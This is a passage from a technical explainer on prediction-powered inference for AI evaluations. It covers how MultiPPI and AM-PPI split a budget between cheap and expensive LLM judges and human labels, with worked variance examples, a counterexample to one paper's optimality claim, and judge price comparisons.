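| Labels alone | 0 | 0 | 600 | ± 3.36 points |
| Cheap judge only | 10,000 | 0 | 590 | ± 1.98 |
| Expensive judge only | 0 | 5,290 | 336 | ± 1.64 |
| Both judges on the same items | 5,420 | 5,420 | 323 | ± 1.59 |
| MultiPPI | 10,000 | 3,520 | 414 | ± 1.41 |

Running both judges on the same items barely improves on using the expensive judge alone. Having the cheap judge score more items than the expensive judge does helps much more. With the expensive judge alone, the evaluator would need a budget of about 810 to get an interval as narrow as MultiPPI's.

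### What the theory guarantees

MultiPPI's main theorem states that if the evaluator knows the covariance matrix of labels and scores exactly, no method within the budget has a lower worst-case mean squared error than MultiPPI, even if it is nonlinear or biased. The worst case is taken over all distributions with that covariance matrix. The proof uses normally distributed scores, for which weighted averages extract all the information about the mean.

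A different method may do better for a particular distribution that isn't normal. For example, a judge's score might help predict the human label much more at the extremes of its scale than in the middle, and a covariance can't capture that difference. Cowen-Breen and colleagues point out that treating nonlinear functions of the scores as additional judges can lower the variance.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the covariance matrix. If the estimate comes from separate data, errors in it don't bias the result, but they lead to poor counts and weights and so to a wider interval. The paper bounds the damage:

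mean squared error ≤ V + (4V₀/γ) × ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖.

Here V is the best achievable variance, V₀ is the variance from labels alone, Σ̂ and Σ are the estimated and true covariance matrices, and the last factor is the square root of the sum of squared errors in the entries of Σ̂. γ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is close to zero when one rater's scores can be predicted almost exactly from the others'. The bound holds only if the error in Σ̂ is at most γ/2.

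Unfortunately, γ is small when the judges are good, because good judges make the human label predictable. In the running example γ is about 0.009, and the evaluator would need more than 4,000 labels before the typical error fell below γ/2. The bound shows that small errors do limited harm, but an evaluator with a few hundred labels can't use it to estimate that harm.

The recommended procedure starts from a burn-in set of items with human labels and all judges' scores:

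1. Estimate the covariance matrix from the burn-in set. In the paper's comparison with 50 labels, the Ledoit–Wolf method, which shrinks the estimate towards a simpler matrix, worked better than the ordinary sample covariance.
2. Solve for the counts and weights.
3. Buy the additional judge scores, and compute the estimate from these and the burn-in set together.

Using the burn-in labels twice wastes none of them, which matters when they are the only labels available. It also introduces the same small bias as in PPI++, which here disappears as the number of labels and the budget grow together.

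### Three experiments with AI judges

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three evaluations. In each, the evaluator started with 250 labelled items and could not buy more, so the budget paid only for judges' scores. The budget ranged up to the price of 2,000 queries to the most expensive judge. They compared MultiPPI with labels alone, PPI++ with each judge separately, and PPI++ with all judges on the same items. They repeated every evaluation 500,000 times, drawing items at random from the dataset each time.

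On Chatbot Arena, the goal was to estimate the share of human votes in which Claude 2.1 beat GPT-4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Pro cost about four times as much as Flash. Among the simpler methods, PPI++ with Flash did best at small budgets and PPI++ with both judges did best at large ones. Pro alone was never the best choice, because its scores correlated no better with the human votes than Flash's did. As the budget grew, MultiPPI spent a larger share of it on items that both judges scored.

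The ProcessBench task was to estimate how many of 500 attempted solutions to olympiad problems were free of errors. The researchers created four judges from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by interrupting its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words and requiring a verdict each time. A long chain of reasoning contains the shorter ones, so getting a verdict at 500 words made the earlier verdicts available at little extra cost. Among the simple methods, short reasoning was best at small budgets, longer reasoning was best at larger ones, and using all four judges together was best only at the highest budgets. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word judge at small budgets and moved towards a chain of judges as the budget grew.

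Longer reasoning made the verdicts correlate better with the labels but didn't remove their bias. In a comparison of reasoning lengths from 50 to 3,000 words, the raw average became more biased as the reasoning got longer. PPI removes that bias, so it still benefited from the better correlation.

**Biographies.** The third evaluation tested how often biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with known facts about them. The judges were groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite instances. Each instance gave a reasoned opinion, and another instance then read the opinions and answered yes, no or uncertain. If it answered uncertain, the group could debate for a second round, and a coin toss settled any case still open. A group's budget was the number of instances times the maximum number of rounds. Adding an instance improved accuracy more than adding a round. The labels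 in this test were also automatic, each being the majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the evaluation measured agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than every alternative tested, at every budget in all three evaluations. The paper plots the gains as curves and has no table of widths, so it gives no single figure for the saving. The 500,000 repetitions make the comparisons very precise for these datasets, but three small datasets and one family of models are weaker evidence about other evaluations. The comparison also excludes methods that treat items differently, such as ASI.

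Coverage was close to 95% with two exceptions. On the biographies, it fell about one point short at large budgets, most clearly for MultiPPI and for PPI++ with all judges. This happened because the labels were used twice, which biases the estimate. With the number of labels fixed at 250, buying more judge scores narrows the interval while the bias grows towards a fixed limit. The shortfall disappeared with 1,000 labels. With only 10 labels, every method's coverage was far below 95%, although MultiPPI still had the smallest errors.

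### Why the best judge changed with the budget

On both Chatbot Arena and ProcessBench, the best single way of using the judges depended on how much money was available. This is partly because of how the experiments were set up. If one budget pays for both labels and judges and there is no limit on items, the budget B appears in the variance formula only as a divisor. The best weights, the best proportions and the best single judge are then the same for a budget of 600 as for one of 6,000.

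The ranking can change when something other than money is fixed, as the number of labels was in the experiments. For very small judge budgets, Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that all the money should go to the one set of judges whose scores explain the most label variance relative to their price. (The theorem as printed says that this set "minimizes" the ratio, but the proof requires the largest.) In the running example, this ratio is almost forty times higher for the cheap judge than for the expensive one. As the budget grows, the cheap judge's average soon becomes precise, and the remaining uncertainty comes from its errors on the 250 labelled items. More queries to the same judge can't reduce this uncertainty, but using a judge with smaller residuals can.

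A fixed benchmark also makes the best split depend on the budget, because the cheap judge can't score more items than the benchmark contains. Many evaluations have a limited budget and a limited number of items, so the allocation problem is worth solving again when the budget changes.

### What a split by numbers leaves out

MultiPPI sets how many items the expensive judge scores and picks those items at random. In the running example, about 2,460 of the 3,520 expensive queries go to easy items, where the expensive judge is no more accurate than the cheap one. These queries cost 123, a fifth of the budget. About 290 of the 414 human labels also go to easy items.

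The weights are also limited, because each judge's weight within a set is the same on every item. Gu and colleagues suggest letting the weights vary by item, so that each predictor counts for more where it is strong, but they leave this to future work because estimating such weights would add bias and complicate the intervals. AM-PPI, the method of Brawand and colleagues, fixes the weights for each combination of judges but chooses the combination separately for each item.

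## How does a router choose a judge and a labelling probability for each item?

Before any judge scores an item, AM-PPI chooses which judges to query and the probability that the item gets a human label. The same budget pays for both, so the two choices depend on each other. Using an expensive judge leaves less money for labels but may also reduce the need for them. Brawand and colleagues derive a rule that weighs these effects for each item and uses the expensive judge only where it saves more than it costs.

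### The estimator and its budget

Write I for the set of judges that an item goes to, f_I for their scores and λ_I for the weights on those scores. The estimate is the average over all items of

λ_I · f_I + (Y − λ_I · f_I) × ξ/π.

This is the formula from the first section, except that the set of judges, I, can change from item to item. With one cheap and one expensive judge, the set can contain either judge or both. With k judges, there are 2^k − 1 possible sets. If only one set is available, the method reduces to ASI with a weight on the judge.

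The judges' errors still cancel, because the evaluator chooses I and π without seeing the label. They cancel even if one judge is lenient and another strict, or if the judges score different kinds of item.

The variance also keeps its form. With n items it is

(Var(Y) + E[r_I × (1/π − 1)]) / n,

where r_I is the expected squared residual that the set I leaves on the item. The evaluator minimises this subject to a single budget:

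E[c_I + π × label price] ≤ b.

Here c_I is the price of querying every judge in the set, and b is the per-item budget. Money can be split freely between judges and labels, unlike in the experiments of Cowen-Breen and colleagues.

### Three choices that depend on one another

The evaluator has to choose a labelling probability, a set of weights and a set of judges. The best choice of each depends on the other two.

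**Labelling probability.** The square-root rule from ASI carries over. Write u for the typical residual √r_I and take the price of a label as 1. Then

π = u/m, or 1 if u is larger than m.

The number m is the same for every item and every set of judges. It is the typical residual at which the labelling probability reaches 1, and it falls as the budget grows.

For each set, the weights λ_I come from a regression of the human label on the judges' scores, in which each item counts in proportion to 1/π − 1. An item that is certain to get a label (π = 1) therefore doesn't count.

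For a given m, the evaluator can score each set of judges on an item by combining its price with the variance it would add, then pick the set with the lowest score. The routing rule below is the formula for this score.

The budget determines m. If the evaluator already knew where every item would go, and no item reached the cap, then

m = average typical residual / (b − average price of the judges).

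The divisor is the share of items that the evaluator can afford to label after paying the judges. In the running example, with a budget of 600, if easy items go to the cheap judge and hard ones to the expensive judge, the judges cost 7 + 150 = 157. That leaves enough for 443 labels across 10,000 items. The average typical residual is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13, so m is 0.13/0.0443, or 2.93. But the evaluator doesn't yet know which judge each item should go to, because that depends on m.

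### The value of one more unit of budget

Brawand and colleagues handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which is related to m by

m = √(nμ × label price).

The multiplier is the rate at which the variance of the estimate falls as the per-item budget rises. In the example, the multiplier m² is 8.6, so adding 10 to the total budget, or 0.001 per item, lowers the variance of one item's contribution by about 0.0086, from 0.612 to 0.604.

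As with one judge, the last dollar spent on labels reduces variance by the same amount on every item below the cap. This makes μ an exchange rate between money and variance. A judge's price and the uncertainty it leaves are in different units, so the router multiplies the price by μ to compare them.

### A simpler form of the routing rule

In the paper, the router sends each item to the set of judges with the lowest value of

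(r_I/n) × (1/π − 1) + μ × c_I + μ × label price × π.

The terms are the variance that remains because the item may go unlabelled, the price of the judges, and the expected price of the label. The rule becomes easier to read after a substitution. With a label price of 1, r_I is m²π² and μ is m²/n, so the cost equals

(m²/n) × (π − π² + c_I + π) = (m²/n) × (1 − (1 − π)² + c_I).

The factor m²/n is the same for every set. The best set is therefore the one with the largest value of

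(1 − π)² − (judge price ÷ label price).

This value is the saving, in labels, compared with sending the item straight to a human. A free judge that was never wrong would save one whole label. The table shows the rule applied to the running example at a budget of 600.

| Item and judge | Typical residual | π | (1 − π)² | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, cheap judge | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.933 | 0.001 | 0.932 |
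| Easy, expensive judge | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.933 | 0.05 | 0.883 |
| Hard, cheap judge | 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.688 | 0.001 | 0.687 |
| Hard, expensive judge | 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.868 | 0.05 | 0.818 |

On an easy item, the expensive judge is no more accurate than the cheap one, so using it would add 0.049 to the price without improving accuracy. On a hard item, it raises (1 − π)² by 0.180 for the same extra price. Easy items should therefore go to the cheap judge and hard ones to the expensive judge, as the calculation of m assumed. This routing gives a 90% interval of ± 1.29 points, compared with ± 1.64 for targeted labelling with the cheap judge alone.

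When labels are rare, the rule becomes simpler still. The expensive judge wins if

(π with the cheap judge − π with the expensive judge) × (2 − the sum of the two) > extra price ÷ label price,

and for small probabilities the second factor is close to 2. The dearer judge is then worth paying for if it lowers the labelling probability by more than half its extra price relative to a label. On the hard items it lowers the probability by 0.102, and half the extra price is 0.0245.

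Savings on labels need to cover only half the price because a more accurate judge both makes the item need a label less often and reduces the variance it adds, even with fewer labels. Under the square-root rule, these two gains are worth about the same when labels are rare.

The rule depends on how much a better judge reduces the typical residual, so an item's difficulty alone doesn't justify using the expensive judge. If both judges are guessing on an item, the router should send it to the cheap judge and give it a high probability of a human label. The router should use the expensive judge for items that it gets right and the cheap judge gets wrong.

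The same test applies to adding a judge to a set. The MultiPPI calculation assumed that the two judges err independently on items of the same difficulty. Under that assumption, and with the best weights, adding the cheap judge's score to the expensive judge's lowers the typical residual on hard items from 0.196 to 0.191. The labelling probability then falls by about 0.0017. This exceeds half the cheap judge's price, which is 0.0005, so hard items should go to both judges, although this narrows the interval by less than 0.01 points.

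At the other extreme, some items are so uncertain that π is 1 for every set of judges. Each set's value is then minus its price, so the router picks the cheapest set even though its score will cancel. The paper's 2^k − 1 sets leave out the empty set. An evaluator could add it, with a value of 0, and avoid paying judges for these items.

### Calibration before the evaluation

Everything in the rule except the prices has to come from data. AM-PPI learns it from a burn-in set of items that already have human labels and every judge's score. The calibration is a loop:

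1. Choose starting weights for each set of judges. The paper's formula divides by the variance of the judge's scores, like the best weight in PPI++.
2. For each set, compute the residuals on the burn-in items and train a model to predict their size from what the evaluator will know about a new item. This gives a difficulty estimate for every set.
3. Find the μ at which the expected spending equals the budget. Each trial value of μ implies a labelling probability for every item and set, and so a choice of judges.
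4. Recompute the weights by the weighted regression, and return to the residuals.

A set of choices that the loop no longer changes is called a *fixed point*.

In the running example, the search for μ in step 3 takes a few trials, which are simpler to follow in terms of m. At m = 2, hard items go to the expensive judge and the evaluation would cost 807, which is over budget. At m = 4, the choice of judges is the same but the cost falls to 482, which is under budget. Repeatedly halving the range between these two values, a method called bisection, gives m = 2.93. Bisection works because a higher μ never increases spending.

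Bisection can fail to match the budget exactly if many items are identical. At m = 11.9, all 3,000 hard items in the example switch judges together, and spending jumps from about 195 to about 266, so no value of μ matches a budget of 230. The evaluator can close the gap by sending a random subset of the hard items to the expensive judge. The jumps are small when difficulty estimates vary smoothly from item to item.

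Brawand and colleagues estimated difficulty with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Their models predicted the absolute residual from simple features, such as the length of a clinical note. For a pass/fail judge, predicting the absolute residual causes the same mismatch as in ASI. In the running example, using error rates instead of their square roots would not change the choice of judges, but it would move labels from easy to hard items and widen the interval from ± 1.29 to ± 1.34.

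Each set of judges needs its own difficulty model and weights. This is manageable for two judges, but ten judges would need 1,023 models. The evaluator can limit the router to some of these sets, such as single judges only. Brawand and colleagues left out the pair of judges in one simulation, and AM-PPI still gave narrower intervals than either judge alone.

### Running the evaluation

Once calibration is over, the settings stay fixed. For each new item, the evaluator

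1. computes the difficulty estimate for every set of judges, without querying any of them
2. picks the set with the lowest cost and queries its judges
3. draws at random, with probability π, whether to buy a human label
4. records the item's contribution to the estimate.

The evaluator then computes the estimate and its interval as in the first section. How an item is handled doesn't depend on the results for other items, so the evaluator can process them in any order or all at once. The labelling probability doesn't depend on the judge's score either, so an uncertain-looking score can't trigger a label.

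The router meets the budget only on average. In the running example, the expected number of labels is 443, with a standard deviation of about 21 from the random draws. An evaluator with a strict limit should therefore plan to spend slightly less than that limit. Spending will also differ from the plan if the new items are harder or easier than those in the burn-in set.

Brawand and colleagues also set a minimum labelling probability of 0.01, so that no residual is multiplied by more than 100. With 10,000 items, this means at least 100 labels on average. The minimum has no effect in the example, where the lowest probability is 0.034. The method doesn't work if the budget can't cover the judges and the minimum number of labels.

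The budget doesn't count the burn-in set, and the final estimate doesn't use it. Leaving it out of the estimate makes the statistics cleaner than in MultiPPI, which uses its burn-in labels twice. The burn-in labels may cost nothing extra if they come from an earlier evaluation. But if the evaluator has to buy 500 of them first, a budget of 600 is really 1,100 plus the price of the judges' scores.

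### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in the paper concerns coverage. It states that the estimate is approximately normal around the true average in large samples, with the variance given above, and that the usual interval therefore has the right coverage. The conditions are:

- The human labels and the judges' scores have finite fourth moments, which rules out distributions with very extreme values. Any bounded score qualifies.
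- Every labelling probability stays above some positive minimum.
- As the burn-in set grows, the estimated weights, labelling probabilities and choice of judges all approach the optimal ones.

The interval's coverage doesn't depend on the last condition. Once the settings are fixed, each new item's contribution is an independent draw whose expected value is the true average, however bad the settings are. The interval is based on the actual spread of these contributions, so the ordinary central limit theorem is enough. The condition does affect the interval's width, because without it the variance may not approach the optimum. These results assume that the new items are a random sample from the population of interest and that there are enough labels for the large-sample approximation to hold.

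By Theorem 2, AM-PPI has lower large-sample variance than every other unbiased estimator of the form above that stays within the budget, keeps π above the minimum and makes its choices without using the labels. These estimators include ASI and PPI++. Brawand and colleagues also show that rescaling the residual term can't lower the variance if the evaluator is free to choose how to predict the label. The restriction that matters is on the prediction, which must be a weighted sum of the judges' scores, with the same weights for every item sent to the same set of judges.

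By Theorem 3, this restriction does not increase the variance if some weighted sum of a set's scores equals the expected human label on every item. AM-PPI then reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have with the same labelling scheme. Judges rarely satisfy this condition. A single judge that scores 0 or 1 satisfies it only if a human would certainly fail every item the judge fails, and would be equally likely to pass each item the judge passes. When the condition is not met, the variance exceeds the bound by an amount that grows with the average squared gap between the weighted score and the expected label, where items with a low labelling probability count most.

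The class also leaves out the chains that MultiPPI uses, in which an expensive judge corrects the cheap judge's scores on a sample of items. AM-PPI corrects scores only with human labels. This makes a large difference if the evaluator can't tell easy items from hard ones. In the running example, again with independent errors, AM-PPI's margin of error would then be at least about ± 1.9 points on a budget of 600, while MultiPPI's would be ± 1.41.

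In the example, an evaluator who knows exactly which items are hard can do better than AM-PPI by running MultiPPI separately on the easy and the hard items and dividing the budget optimally between them. The interval would then be ± 1.21, compared with ± 1.27 for AM-PPI with its best weights. Most of the gain comes from the easy items, where the expensive judge checks a random eighth of the cheap judge's verdicts.

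### Why a fixed point need not be the best solution

Theorem 2 relies on a further claim, which a small example shows to be false. In the May 2026 version, Brawand and colleagues argue that any settings that satisfy all their conditions together are a *global* minimum, so no other settings give a lower variance. If this were true, an evaluator whose calibration had settled could be sure of having the best settings.

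Suppose half the items have label 0 and half have label 1, and the evaluator can tell the two types apart. The only judge is free and gives every item a score of 1. The budget covers labels for a quarter of the items.

With a weight of 1/2, the weighted score is 0.5 on every item. Every residual is then 0.5 in size, so the best labelling rule is uniform, with π = 0.25. And with uniform labelling, the best weight is the average label, which is 1/2. Each choice is the best response to the other, so all the paper's conditions hold. The excess variance, meaning the part beyond Var(Y), is

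0.25 × (1/0.25 − 1) = 0.75.

Now set the weight to 0. The residual is 0 on items with the label 0 and 1 on the others. The evaluator labels the first type at the minimum rate of 0.01 and the second type at 0.49, which costs the same. The excess variance is

0.5 × 0 × (1/0.01 − 1) + 0.5 × 1 × (1/0.49 − 1) = 0.52.

When Var(Y), which is 0.25, is included, the interval at the fixed point is about 14% wider than it needs to be. Changing only the weight or only the labelling probabilities would widen it further, so the evaluator has to change both to narrow it. If the labelling probabilities always adapt to the weight, 1/2 is the worst weight between 0 and 1.

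The calibration loop is unlikely to stay at this fixed point. From a weight of 0.4, the next rounds give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.28, and the loop continues towards 0. But it can get stuck at a worse weight if the example changes slightly, so that 60% of the items have the label 0 and 40% the label 1. If the loop then starts from a weight of 1, as in plain PPI, it settles at 0.98 with an excess variance of 0.84. If it starts from 0.4, it settles close to 0 with an excess variance of 0.25. Both results are stable, and the interval from the first is almost 50% wider.

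The error in the proof is in the step from separate to joint optimality. The variance is a convex function of the labelling probabilities when the weights are fixed, and a convex function of the weights when the probabilities are fixed. Such a function is called *biconvex*, and it need not be convex in both together. Brawand and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not. They argue that one can substitute the best weights and then minimise over each item's labelling probability separately. But the best weights depend on the probabilities of all items, so after the substitution the probabilities can no longer be optimised separately.

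The difficulty is well known in optimisation. The usual approach to such problems is to improve one block of variables at a time, which *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025) describes as a heuristic. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) calls a pair of values a "bistable point" if each is optimal given the other. The true optimum must be a bistable point, but a function can have several bistable points, and the starting values determine which one the method reaches.

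If the weights are fixed, the routing and labelling rules together still give the lowest possible variance for the budget, provided that the difficulty estimates are right and spending matches the budget. The calculations for the running example with a weight of 1 are therefore unaffected. The best member of the class in Theorem 2 is also still a fixed point, though the loop may not reach it. It need not be unique, since a weight near 0 and a weight near 1 do equally well in the example with equal halves.

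It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The judge in the example is useless, and an evaluator who could recognise the two types would already know every label. The paper's formula for the starting weights also fails for a constant judge because its scores have zero variance, so the example doesn't show where the published algorithm would end up. However, a constant score has a practical use, since adding one to a set of judges is the standard way to give a regression an intercept, which recentres the scores.

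To guard against a poor fixed point, the evaluator can run the calibration from several starting weights and keep the settings for which the formula predicts the lowest variance on burn-in items held back from the fitting. This takes little extra compute. Neither a poor fixed point nor this selection harms coverage, because the evaluator chooses the settings before drawing any labels used in the estimate.

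## At which budgets does mixing beat both judges, and by how much?

Routing items between the two judges beats using either alone at intermediate budgets. In the running example, it narrows the interval by about a fifth compared with the better single judge, at the budgets where it helps most. With very little money, an evaluator can't afford the expensive judge even on the hard items. With a lot of money, most of the estimate's precision comes from human labels, and the choice of judge hardly matters.

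### The running example from 150 to 3,000

Inserting the square-root rule for labels into the variance formula gives the variance of one item's contribution as

Var(Y) − T + S²/(b − C).

Here C is the average judge price per item, S is the average typical residual, T is the average squared residual, and b is the per-item budget. A label costs 1, and the formula holds as long as no labelling probability reaches 1.

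| | C | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge on every item | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.082 |
| Expensive judge on every item | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Routed (easy items to the cheap judge, hard ones to the expensive judge) | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.019 |

Routing leaves the same residuals as the expensive judge, because the two judges are equally accurate on easy items. It costs less than a third as much. If a judge must score all 10,000 items, the 90% intervals are as follows.

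| Total budget | Cheap judge | Expensive judge | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ± 3.13 points | unaffordable | ± 3.13 (cheap judge only) |
| 300 | ± 2.23 | unaffordable | ± 1.96 |
| 600 | ± 1.64 | ± 2.28 | ± 1.29 |
| 1,000 | ± 1.33 | ± 1.24 | ± 1.08 |
| 3,000 | ± 0.94 | ± 0.90 | ± 0.89 |

The figures in the table do not account for the minimum labelling probability of 0.01. Enforcing it would widen the intervals at a budget of 150 to about ± 3.3 and the expensive judge's interval at a budget of 600 to about ± 2.4.

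The hard items move to the expensive judge between budgets of 195 and 266, as calculated earlier. The gain from mixing over the better single judge peaks at 21% near a budget of 600, below the budget of about 813 where the two single judges are equally good. The gain falls to 13% at 1,000 and 1% at 3,000.

The gain almost disappears at a budget of 3,000 because even a human label on every item would leave an interval of ± 0.82. That uncertainty doesn't apply if the target is the average over exactly these 10,000 items. The intervals at 3,000 are then ± 0.46 for the cheap judge, ± 0.36 for the expensive one and ± 0.33 with routing. Routing therefore still narrows the interval by 9% at 3,000, compared with 30% at 600.

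Brawand and colleagues find that as the budget grows, the best choice shifts from the cheap judge to a mixture, and then to the expensive judge. The example never reaches that last stage, because the expensive judge would have to be noticeably better on the easy items too. At budgets above about 5,700, the router doesn't use the expensive judge at all, because the evaluator can afford a human label on every hard item.

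### Mixing at random

Using two judges doesn't by itself narrow the interval. Suppose the evaluator has 600 to spend and sends a random 30% of all items to the expensive judge, whatever their difficulty. The judges' bill is the same as with routing, 157. The average typical residual is now

0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.193,

compared with 0.13 for routing. The interval is ± 1.67, slightly wider than the ± 1.64 from the cheap judge alone. All of the gain therefore comes from matching judges to items. Brawand and colleagues found the same in a simulation: when they replaced the routing rule with a random choice, AM-PPI did no better than ASI with a single judge.

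### A rule of thumb and its limits

Three numbers give a rough idea of the gain without a full calculation. Brawand and colleagues derive it from a model with two kinds of item, which the running example follows:

- p is the share of easy items, on which both judges have the same small squared residual, r_e.
- δ is the fraction by which the expensive judge reduces the squared residual on hard items, from r_h to r_h(1 − δ).
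- φ is the expensive judge's price divided by the per-item budget.

In the example p is 0.7, δ is 0.84, and at a budget of 600 φ is 0.83.

When labels are rare, S²/(b − C) is much larger than Var(Y) − T, so the variances can be compared through that term alone. Against the expensive judge, S is the same with and without routing and cancels. If the cheap judge's price is close to zero, C is (1 − p) times the expensive judge's price, and the variance with the expensive judge divided by the variance with routing is

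(1 − (1 − p)φ) / (1 − φ) = 1 + pφ/(1 − φ).

Routing gains more when there are many easy items and when the expensive judge would use up most of the budget.

Against the cheap judge, routing costs more but lowers S. If easy items contribute almost nothing to S, then S² falls by the factor 1 − δ, and the ratio of variances is

(1 − (1 − p)φ) / (1 − δ).

Routing does better if this is above 1, which requires δ > (1 − p)φ. The improvement on hard items must exceed the share of the budget it uses.

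Both formulas assume that labels are rare, the cheap judge is nearly free and the evaluator can tell easy items from hard ones. The formula for the cheap judge also assumes that r_e is far smaller than r_h. Both formulas give ratios of variances, so the ratio of interval widths is the square root of each. The next table compares their predictions with those of the full formula in the running example.

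| Budget | Narrower than expensive judge: predicted | Actual | Narrower than cheap judge: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 44% | 54% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 13% | 57% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 1% | 59% | 6% |

The formula's predicted gain over the cheap judge is far too high, even though r_e is only 4% of r_h. Easy items are no longer negligible once the expensive judge handles the hard ones, because S depends on square roots and most items are easy. Easy items then contribute 0.07 to S, and hard items contribute 0.06. The formula also predicts that the gain over the cheap judge grows with the budget, but it shrinks because item sampling makes up a growing part of the variance.

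The rule of thumb also gives a break-even budget that is too low: 179, when sending every hard item to the expensive judge beats the cheap judge only above about 240. An evaluator who already has estimates of S and T should use the full formula, which is hardly more work.

### If some items can go unjudged

The cheap-only range at small budgets exists because a judge has to score every item, which is the usual design. In Kim's (2026) *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, for example, a language model rates every item and people rate a subsample. Brawand and colleagues also keep the number of items fixed, so small budgets in their experiments can't afford the expensive judge. An evaluator who wants only the average can instead judge a random subset.

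With N judged items and a total budget B, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(Y) − T)/N + S²/(B − CN).

The sum is smallest when the number of labels per judged item is

S × √(C / (Var(Y) − T)).

If S² equals T, meaning that every item is equally hard, this is the best uniform rate of Angelopoulos and colleagues. Inserting it gives a variance of K/B, where

K = (√(C × (Var(Y) − T)) + S)².

For a label price other than 1, S is multiplied by the square root of that price. In the running example:

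- cheap judge: K = (√(0.001 × 0.168) + 0.22)² = 0.054
- expensive judge: K = (√(0.05 × 0.231) + 0.13)² = 0.056
- routed: K = (√(0.0157 × 0.231) + 0.13)² = 0.036

The width depends on the square root of K, so routing gives an interval 18% narrower than the cheap judge and 20% narrower than the expensive one, however small the budget. With only a handful of labels, though, the large-sample intervals are unreliable. These figures apply until the best N reaches the 10,000 available items, which happens at a budget of about 180 for the cheap judge, 500 for routing and 1,100 for the expensive judge. Beyond that point, it is best to judge every item.

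| Total budget | Cheap judge | Expensive judge | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ± 3.13 (8,350 items judged) | ± 3.19 (1,360) | ± 2.55 (3,020) |
| 300 | ± 2.23 (all) | ± 2.26 (2,720) | ± 1.81 (6,050) |
| 600 | ± 1.64 (all) | ± 1.59 (5,430) | ± 1.29 (all) |
| 1,000 | ± 1.33 (all) | ± 1.24 (9,050) | ± 1.08 (all) |

The expensive judge benefits most when the evaluator can judge fewer items. At a budget of 600, its interval shrinks from ± 2.28 to ± 1.59, because the evaluator no longer spends 500 of the 600 on judging. Its interval becomes narrower than the cheap judge's at a budget of about 400 rather than 813. The router no longer relies on the cheap judge alone at any budget, because with less money the evaluator judges fewer items but still spends about 0.05 on each, enough to make the expensive judge worthwhile on hard items.

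The best number of items to judge is the same if the target is the average over the fixed benchmark, because the variance is then lower by Var(Y)/10,000 whatever N is.

Some evaluators need a score for every item, for instance to flag individual bad outputs as well as estimate the average. The first budget table applies to them. If another team has already paid for the scores, the judge's price in the formulas is zero.

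### What judges cost in late 2026

The prices in the running example are realistic for some evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists its most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* lists the small model Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, so the large model costs eight times as much per token. The gap per verdict can be much wider because a strong judge usually reasons at length before it answers.

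Suppose that an item and the grading instructions take up 2,000 tokens. A small judge that replies in 200 tokens costs

2,000 × $1/million + 200 × $5/million = $0.003.

A frontier judge that produces 3,350 tokens of reasoning costs

2,000 × $8/million + 3,350 × $40/million = $0.15.

If a human label costs $3 (six minutes of work at $30 an hour), these are exactly the prices in the running example, 0.001 and 0.05.

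Human labels have no list price, and their cost varies far more than that of AI judges. A crowdworker may need a minute to compare two short answers, while a doctor may need hours to check a long hospital record. The next table holds the two judges' dollar prices and error rates fixed, varies the price of a human label, and sets the budget to the price of 600 labels. The evaluator may leave items unjudged.

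| Price of a human label | Prices of the two judges, in labels | Cheap judge | Expensive judge | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 0.01 and 0.5 | ± 1.75 | ± 3.16 | ± 1.75 (cheap judge only) |
| $3 | 0.001 and 0.05 | ± 1.64 | ± 1.59 | ± 1.29 |
| $30 | 0.0001 and 0.005 | ± 1.63 | ± 1.21 | ± 1.19 |
| $300 | 0.00001 and 0.0005 | ± 1.62 | ± 1.18 | ± 1.18 |

Routing between these two judges is useful only in the $3 row. When labels cost 30 cents, a frontier verdict costs half as much as the label it is meant to replace, so the evaluator should leave out the frontier judge. When labels cost $30 or more, running the frontier judge on all 10,000 items costs $1,500 out of a budget of at least $18,000. Routing would cut that cost to $471, and the savings would buy 34 labels on top of about 550.

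A quick way to check whether routing is likely to help is to calculate φ, the expensive judge's price divided by the per-item budget. With 70% easy items, φ must exceed 0.13 for routing to make the interval 5% narrower than the expensive judge's, even by the optimistic rule of thumb. In the $30 row, φ is 0.08, so the gain would be less than 5%.

Discounts lower φ further. Anthropic's rate card for the preceding generation of models lists batch processing at half price, which suits evaluations that aren't needed within minutes. Longer inputs, longer reasoning and a large number of items that all need scores raise φ. A company that monitors a million outputs with the judges above would pay $150,000 to run the frontier judge on all of them, far more than the $18,000 it would pay for 600 labels at $30 each. If it needs only the average, it can judge a random subset. Routing then narrows the interval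 by about 9%, compared with 18% in the running example, because labels are more expensive relative to judges.

The cost of AI judges affects research. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what language-model judges overlook, used three commercial judges and stopped running a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost. Oz lists that model at $3 and $15 per million tokens, well below the price of Fable 5.2.

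### Judges with the same price and different strengths

If two judges cost the same, each item should go to the judge with the smaller typical residual for that item. Since neither judge is cheaper, there is no range of budgets where it is best to use only the cheap one. The gain from mixing depends on how much the judges' strengths differ.

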